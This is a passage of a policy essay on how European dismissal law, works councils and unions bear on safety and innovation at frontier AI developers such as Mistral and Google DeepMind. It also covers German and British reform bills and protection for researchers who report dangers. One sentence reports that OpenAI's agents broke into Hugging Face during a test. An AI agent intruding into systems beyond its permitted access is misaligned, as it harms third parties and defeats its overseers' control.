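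The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter is only for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that currently means models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Mistral's Large 4, which came out after the rating, probably qualifies. If each of its 4,000 chips managed 10^15 useful calculations a second, which is plausible for recent chips, two months of training would come to

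4,000 × 10^15 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds = about 2 × 10^25

Companies that sign the safety chapter make these commitments, among others:

- They adopt a safety framework that is state of the art, which METR (2025) notes the code defines as going beyond best practice.
- They let qualified outsiders test a model, unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find suitable testers after a reasonable effort.
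- They report serious incidents to the authorities.
- They do not retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

Mistral has therefore accepted the same duties as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). None of the three Chinese companies in the safety rating is on the Commission's list of signatories.

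Mistral may also have a framework that the public has not seen. Signatories must give the full document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but must publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company behind the frontier can also more easily use the exemption for models as safe as existing ones. So Mistral could be following the code while publishing almost nothing, and only the AI Office would know.

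### Works councils have few rights over the product

In principle, a works council could raise dangers that individual employees are afraid to report. European law gives these councils considerable rights over new technology, but mainly over technology that affects staff.

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess the use of AI. French works councils have a right to be consulted about new technology, and courts enforce it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend its new AI tools until it had finished consulting the council.

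At an AI developer, these rights would cover a tool that grades engineers' code, but not the decision to release a model's weights. IBM, which builds its own models, has agreed on rules about AI with its German works council, but they concern the AI it uses on its staff.

French law goes a little further. A staff representative who believes in good faith that the company's products seriously threaten public health or the environment can raise a formal alert, which the employer must investigate with the representative. A model that gave useful help with making a pathogen might qualify, but no court seems to have considered the question. French companies must also consult their works council every year on their strategy, although they don't have to follow its opinion.

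Mistral is large enough that French law requires it to hold works council elections. There is no public record of a council there taking a position on a model's safety.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London staff have organised more than staff at any other frontier developer, mainly over military use of AI. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and many staff also object to its work for the Israeli and American armed forces.

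In spring 2026, Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The company told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that the company declined to recognise the union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

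The unions were dissatisfied with the talks, and on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot and oblige an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays a WIRED report in which a union official says management treated the talks as a formality. The company says it has acted in good faith throughout. Reported figures for the number of people recognition would cover range from 1,000 to 1,200.

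*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that automates killing. Management argues that the law entitles staff to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday. Management is largely right about the legal minimum. If the committee orders recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything more requires its consent. The staff's best hope of a wider deal is that the company can't easily replace them.

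The campaign has achieved little so far that would not have happened anyway. Google let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The most useful concession came from the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, reported in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She made public a clause that bans researchers for life from disparaging the company, and Steinhorn writes that the company is now looking to amend it because of her public campaigning. Amending the clause would matter for safety as well as for military work.

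American staff have sometimes achieved more without a recognised union. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees signed a letter against it. But in April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The 2018 protest was much larger, and AI talent was scarce, so numbers and bargaining power probably mattered more than legal protection.

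### Do employee representatives make companies more cautious?

Researchers have looked at financial risk and investment, which are different from the risk of harming the public. Their results conflict.

In theory, employees should be more cautious than shareholders. A shareholder can spread money across many companies and gains without limit if a bet succeeds, while an employee has one job to lose and a mostly fixed salary. Consistent with this, Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck found that listed American companies in which employees held a significant block of shares took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly than others. But companies may have given staff shares for reasons that also affect risk, such as a threatened takeover.

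German law allows a better comparison, because employees' share of board seats depends on a company's size. In companies with more than 2,000 staff, employees get half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Chen Lin, Thomas Schmid and Yuhai Xuan compared companies on either side of this threshold and found that those above it borrowed more. They suggest that banks lend more readily where employees have power, because banks and employees both mainly want the company to survive. On this view, employees make the business safer for lenders, but the company then offsets some of that safety by taking on more debt.

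Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a reform that ended employees' right to a third of board seats in smaller German stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it in older ones. Companies that kept employees on the board invested more in buildings and equipment, and the study found no clear effect on their borrowing. This counts against the idea that employee directors make companies too cautious.

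In Finland, a 1991 law gave staff in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that the law had small effects at most, and their interviews suggested that representatives mainly helped information flow. That could still be valuable at an AI developer, where a researcher's doubts about a test may never reach the people who decide whether to release a model.

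None of these studies measures harm to outsiders, and employees do not always take the public's side. At Volkswagen, employees held half the board seats while the company cheated on diesel emissions. Representatives whose main job is to protect employment may be reluctant to delay a profitable product.

### How much Mistral's record tells us

The strongest argument that Mistral is careless is that it broke a specific promise and its products are hard to correct. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so it can't withdraw one of these if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove the safeguards. It therefore has more reason to test these models before release than a company that can switch its models off. The Future of Life Institute's experts also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

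Mistral's best defence is that its models add little danger. When Large 4 came out, anyone could already download stronger Chinese models, so someone looking for help with a cyberattack gained almost nothing from it. American developers produce more paperwork but have still had problems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the experts criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not treated dissenting staff as well as their policies implied, while there were no reported cases of retaliation at Mistral.

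This defence is a good reason for Mistral to test less than OpenAI, but not to publish nothing. A short document comparing each new model with those already available would take little work. I still would not conclude that Mistral's staff are less careful than xAI's, because the gap between the two scores is small and Mistral's depends so much on what it has not published.

### Why the comparison can't isolate labour law

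American companies all have at-will employment, but their scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. That range is six times the gap between xAI and Mistral, so something other than dismissal law must explain most of the differences.

Capability is one possible explanation for the differences in safety scores. The three companies with the highest scores also build the most capable models. They have more dangerous abilities to test for, more money to pay testers, and more attention from governments. The Chinese developers, which are behind the American leaders, also score below 1. Mistral's low score may therefore have more to do with being a smaller company behind the frontier than with being French.

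Regulation can't explain a difference between European and American developers either, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. If European rules make developers more careful, they should affect Anthropic and OpenAI too. American states are adding similar duties. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

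Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, so it can't be classed as simply European or American. Its score falls between those of OpenAI and Meta, as one would expect if neither British employment law nor American ownership mattered much.

A comparison within one company would be more informative. Several American developers employ researchers in London, Paris or Zurich as well as in California, under the same managers and safety policies but different dismissal laws. If job security encourages people to speak up, staff in Paris should raise more concerns per person than colleagues doing similar work in San Francisco. The companies could get these numbers from their internal reporting channels, but none has published them by office.

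## Would easier dismissal help Europe build frontier AI?

Easier dismissal would probably help Europe's established companies move staff and money into AI. It would do much less for a specialist developer such as Mistral, because layoffs cost it little compared with its other spending. Most of the reforms under discussion are too narrow to help even the established companies. The EU has left dismissal law out of its planned company regime, Germany's bill covers less than 1% of employees, and Britain is making dismissal harder. Easier dismissal for highly paid staff would also weaken the position of the researchers most likely to notice a danger, unless a separate law protected them.

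### A reform for the best-paid tenth

Coatanlem and Coste propose keeping the current dismissal rules for all but the best-paid 10% of employees. For that group, companies could restructure roughly as they do in Denmark. In Germany, the threshold would be €6,079 a month before tax, or about €73,000 a year. Most research staff at large German companies earn more than that.

For workers above the threshold, courts and officials could not block or delay a restructuring that a company thought necessary, and works councils could not add unnecessary burdens. Severance would fall. Dismissed workers would rely on unemployment benefits and retraining. The proposal rests on the assumption that this is enough because highly paid engineers rarely stay unemployed for long. The rule would apply in every industry, partly because a court might strike down a law that singled out technology workers.

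Germany set a precedent for easier dismissal in 2019, when it let large banks end the contracts of highly paid risk-takers without justifying the dismissal to a court. The aim was to attract bankers from London after Brexit.

Coatanlem and Coste predict that cutting German restructuring costs to 3 months of pay would raise technology and biotech R&D from 0.6% of GDP to more than 1.5%, if layoff costs explain the whole difference between countries. Cette and Lopez estimate that American-style dismissal rules would raise German R&D capital by about 30%, which implies that technology and biotech R&D would rise to only about 0.8% of GDP, an increase of about €8 billion a year. A reform limited to high earners might achieve less, since Cette and Lopez's estimate is for dismissal rules in general.

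The proposal might have saved SAP, an established company, about €1.1 billion on the 3,479 jobs it cut in Germany. Its recent restructuring cost roughly €340,000 per job, whereas three months' pay for someone on €100,000 is €25,000. The saving would have been nearly a quarter of SAP's operating profit in 2024, but only about a thirtieth of what Meta spent that year on data centres, servers and other equipment.

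The proposal fits Saint-Paul's theory better than Griffith and Macartney's. When a research project fails, most of the people a company has to dismiss are well paid. When a carmaker succeeds with electric cars, many of the people whose skills become obsolete are production workers who earn less than the threshold, so replacing them would cost as much as before. Software companies have few such workers, so the reform would help them whether a project fails or succeeds.

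### How Denmark, Switzerland and Austria share the cost

In Denmark, an employer has to document its decision to dismiss staff, give notice, and inform staff representatives and the regional labour market council. No court reviews its business reasons. The state bears much of the cost instead. According to Works in Progress, it spends 2% of GDP on retraining and rehiring the unemployed.

Danish unemployment insurance pays up to 90% of previous earnings for up to two years, but only up to a ceiling of about 21,000 kroner (€2,800) a month. (Coatanlem and Coste give the ceiling as 21,000 euros, which must be a slip.) An engineer who earned 60,000 kroner a month would therefore get about 35% of her pay. A single engineer in Germany who earned a similar salary already gets about as much, though usually for a year at most if she is under 50. Copying the Danish system for high earners would leave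 them with as little job security as in Denmark and only slightly more income support than they have now.

Switzerland is a better model for this group. Employers can end a contract for almost any reason that is not abusive, with one to three months' notice and usually no severance. Unemployment insurance then pays 70% or 80% of earnings up to 148,200 francs a year, so a well-paid engineer can receive more than 8,000 francs a month. Since 2014, however, companies with at least 250 staff have had to negotiate a social plan when they dismiss 30 or more.

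Since 2003, Austrian employers have paid 1.53% of each new employee's wages into a severance fund, and employees keep the money when they change jobs. Under the old system, an employer paid a lump sum when it dismissed someone, and a worker who resigned usually got nothing.

In Saint-Paul's formula, the extra cost of a worker rises with the chance that her product will fail. The Austrian contribution is the same for a washing-machine factory and an AI start-up, so it does not penalise risk. It also reduces what an experienced engineer loses by leaving a secure job for a new company.

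But four years of contributions to a severance fund come to less than one month's pay, and the fund would not remove the social plans, delays and settlements that make layoffs expensive in Germany and France.

### From the Draghi report to EU Inc

Mario Draghi's 2024 report brought the argument into EU policy. He wrote that higher restructuring costs put European companies at a "huge disadvantage" in highly innovative industries, where the winner takes most of the market. Coatanlem and Coste say he included the argument on their recommendation, so his report is not independent evidence for their claim. He also recommended an EU-wide legal status for innovative companies, with common rules on company law, insolvency and a few aspects of labour law.

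In January 2025 the Commission adopted the idea in its Competitiveness Compass, a plan for the European economy. It promised a "28th regime", a set of rules that companies could choose instead of one of the 27 national systems. The regime would cover labour law, among other areas, and reduce the cost of failure.

That November, Marc Lemaître, who heads the Commission's research department, said high restructuring costs might be part of the reason Europe shies away from disruptive innovation, Science|Business reported. Two days later Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organisation, suggested using the 28th regime to deal with these costs. Lamy is one of the donors whom Coatanlem and Coste thank for making their research possible.

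Labour law was then dropped from the plan. In a resolution of 20 January 2026, the European Parliament asked for a regime that focused mainly on company rules. In February the ETUC (2026) complained that the Commission had not explained how it would safeguard national labour law. The Commission published its EU Inc proposal on 18 March. According to the European Commission's *EU Inc* page, national employment, social and tax laws would continue to apply in full. The Commission asked Parliament and the member states to agree on the proposal by the end of 2026.

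EU Inc would make it quicker to set up a company. It would also make it easier to wind up an insolvent start-up, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Neither change would affect a large company that wants to close a failed division. The EU-wide scheme for employee stock options would probably be the most useful part for AI developers, because frontier developers pay much of their staff's income in shares.

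Unions still object. Social Europe's *EU Inc Is a Deregulation Tool in Disguise* (2026) warns that companies would register wherever the rules are weakest. That is a real risk for employees' seats on company boards, which would follow the rules of the country of registration, according to EUbusiness. The risk is smaller for dismissal law, which generally depends on where people work.

The Commission is still considering the question of layoffs and plans a study of restructuring in 2026 to assess whether the rules hold back start-ups and other innovative firms.

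Coatanlem and Coste see advantages in an EU law on dismissing high earners, because it would give companies one rule for 27 countries and a new national government could not repeal it. But they think governments are unlikely to agree to one soon. In an Italian referendum in June 2025, 89% of voters supported stricter dismissal rules, although turnout was about 30%.

### Germany loosens its rules a little

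In Germany, the governing parties agreed on a bill in July 2026 and the cabinet approved it on 18 November, but parliament still has to pass it. *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026) reports that the bill includes a 12-month transition, so the new rule could not take effect before 2028.

The threshold is 1.75 times the income ceiling for pension contributions, or €177,450 a year in 2026. Hartmann, in *Separating from High Earners*, estimates that well under 1% of employees earn enough to meet it.

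Today, if a German court finds that a dismissal had no valid reason, the employee normally keeps the job. Under the plan, an employer could ask the court to end a high earner's contract anyway, without giving a reason, in return for severance. The law caps severance at 12 months' pay, or 18 for older staff with long service, and courts often award less. Hartmann expects settlements to become cheaper because employees could no longer threaten to return to their jobs.

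Suppose a company closes a 500-person division in which 25 people earn €200,000, 275 earn €90,000 and 200 earn €60,000. The table uses assumed closure costs of 31 months of pay for each employee under the ordinary rules, 6 months for those the German bill covers and 3 months for those the high-earner proposal covers.

| Rules | Salary threshold | Staff covered | Cost of the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
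| Today | none | 0 | €108 million |
| German bill | €177,450 | 25 | €97 million |
| Coatanlem and Coste | about €73,000 | 300 | €38 million |

The German bill would save about a tenth of the cost, and the other proposal nearly two thirds. The Economic Council, a business association close to the Christian Democrats, wanted to set the threshold at the pension ceiling itself, €101,400, according to *Wirtschaftsrat fordert Abfindungsoption für Spitzenverdiener* (2026). In this example, that threshold would cover the same 25 people.

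The number of AI staff covered also depends on which kinds of pay count. Schebitz (2026), in *Kündigungsschutz für Gutverdiener*, describes the ministry's draft as applying to people with a very high, contractually fixed salary. Under that description, a researcher with a €150,000 salary and €500,000 a year in shares would keep full protection.

Another part of the bill may matter more for innovation. Until the end of 2030, companies could hire people on fixed-term contracts without stating a reason, for up to four years in total and with up to six extensions, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Regierung erleichtert Befristungen von Jobs* (2026). An employer could give someone seven contracts of about seven months each, and decide at the end of each one whether the project was worth continuing.

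Manera and Uccioli found that European firms introduced more new products after similar reforms. But a researcher with offers from American companies is unlikely to accept a seven-month contract. The German state bank KfW also notes that fixed-term contracts give employees less reason to learn skills specific to their firm, and Hall and Soskice saw those skills as the strength of German industry.

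### Britain tightens them

Germany is about to limit what a dismissed top researcher can win in court, but Britain is strengthening protection against dismissal. From 1 January 2027, the Employment Rights Act, passed in December 2025, will let employees claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. The Act also removes the cap on compensation, which was a year's pay or about £120,000, whichever was lower. Few ordinary workers lose more than that, so removing the cap mainly benefits the highly paid.

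In Britain, closing a failed project is still a fair reason for redundancy, and the company doesn't need anyone's approval. An employer that follows the procedure will therefore pay little more than before, but one that skips consultation on a mass layoff now risks up to 180 days' pay per person, twice the earlier maximum. The shorter waiting period for protection against unfair dismissal will most affect young laboratories, as DeepMind once was.

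### Objections and replies

According to AK Europa, Esther Lynch, who leads the ETUC, argues that innovation is strongest where collective bargaining is robust. Murphy and colleagues give her some support, finding that industries patent more where unions and employers coordinate wages. But this is not an argument against easy dismissal itself. Denmark combines easy dismissal with collective agreements that cover about 80% of employees, so both sides can cite it as an example.

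Cheaper layoffs could also shift costs from companies to taxpayers. Coatanlem and Coste reply that much of the cost of layoffs consists of losses a business runs up while negotiating its closure, which the state would not have to cover. They add that most high earners find work long before their benefits run out. That is reasonable in normal times, but less so if demand for AI collapsed and many companies laid off engineers at once.

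They concede that some high earners are near the end of their careers and would struggle to find new work, and suggest that contracts or collective agreements could protect them. But if unions won such clauses widely, much of the old cost of dismissal would return.

A law that treats people differently by income may conflict with the German constitution, and Hartmann expects challenges on grounds of equal treatment. The bank rule shows that an exception is possible, but it is easier to justify than a threshold based on pay alone because it covers people whose decisions can endanger a bank. Employees could also negotiate their pay to stay below a sharp threshold. For example, someone offered a fixed salary of €180,000 could ask for €177,000 and a larger bonus, and keep her protection against dismissal.

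Acharya and colleagues' theory suggests a more serious problem. Suppose a researcher in Germany is due a large bonus in June, and her employer dismisses her in January with three months' notice. Even if a court found no valid reason for the dismissal, it could end her contract as of April, and she would lose the bonus. This is close to what the two video-game developers accused Activision of doing. Unless the court voided the dismissal on some other ground, such as bad faith, the reform would bring back the threat that may make employees less willing to work on risky projects. Parliament could prevent this by explicitly excluding bad-faith dismissals, as American states with the good-faith exception do.

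The German debate has mostly been about other things. In Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Schweitzers Reformplänen für Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), the head of the union Verdi warns about fixed-term contracts. *Pläne zur Schwächung des Kündigungsschutzes* (2026), from the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, argues that both data and law count against weaker protection. Employers want looser rules for middle and lower incomes as well, according to *Arbeitgeber fordern Lockerung des Kündigungsschutzes* (2026). That would give up the main political advantage of a high-earner reform, which is that it leaves most voters' jobs alone.

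### The researchers who would lose protection

Most of the people best placed to notice that an AI model is dangerous are senior researchers, and a high-earner exemption would apply to them first. How much protection they would lose depends on what they report and to whom. One example is a researcher in Munich with a fixed salary of €200,000 after the German bill takes effect.

An employee in Germany who tells the authorities that her company skipped a risk assessment required by the AI Act keeps strong protection. Germany's 2023 whistleblower law bans retaliation and makes the employer prove that it had another reason for the dismissal. Hartmann explains that a court could end a contract in return for severance only if the dismissal's sole defect was the lack of a valid reason. A dismissal that is void on another ground stays void, and retaliation should count as such a ground, so she would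 get her job back.

Now suppose she argues inside the company that a model is too dangerous to release, although releasing it would break no law. Whistleblower law probably does not cover her. A general German rule against punishing employees for exercising their rights might protect her, but she would usually have to prove her employer's motive. Today the employer would also have to prove a valid reason for dismissing her, and she would keep her job if it could not. Under the bill, it could fail to prove one and still dismiss her, owing her at most a year's pay, and €200,000 is a small sum for a company such as Anthropic.

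The bill keeps one safeguard that American researchers lack. A German employer must tell the works council, if there is one, why it wants to dismiss someone, or the dismissal is void. At least a few colleagues would therefore hear the company's reasons. The high-earner proposal is riskier here because it would limit the role of works councils. It would also make it easier to hide retaliation in a layoff. Social selection rules now require a German company to justify why it dismissed one engineer and kept another. Without them, a company could close a small team to get rid of one person.

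Separate protection against retaliation, like the American public policy exception, could remove much of the conflict between easier dismissal and protecting staff who report dangers, because it doesn't make a failed project more expensive to close. For AI staff, the protection would have to apply at any salary and cover serious dangers even where no law forbids them. It would also have to cover disclosures to qualified outside evaluators, since some of the disputed dismissals at OpenAI involved contact with one. Letting dismissed staff keep their shares until a court decides would help senior researchers more than extra severance would.

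Even under such a law, motives would be hard to prove, especially when a company dismisses 200 people at once and the one who complained is among them. Putting the burden of proof on the employer helps, but it gives staff who expect to lose their jobs a reason to file weak complaints first. The American record also suggests that a legal right may do little for researchers who have no union to help them use it.

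Switzerland makes dismissal easy but gives whistleblowers little protection. Its parliament rejected a whistleblower law in 2020. An employee who proves that her dismissal was abusive usually still loses the job and can win no more than six months' pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have AI researchers in Zurich.
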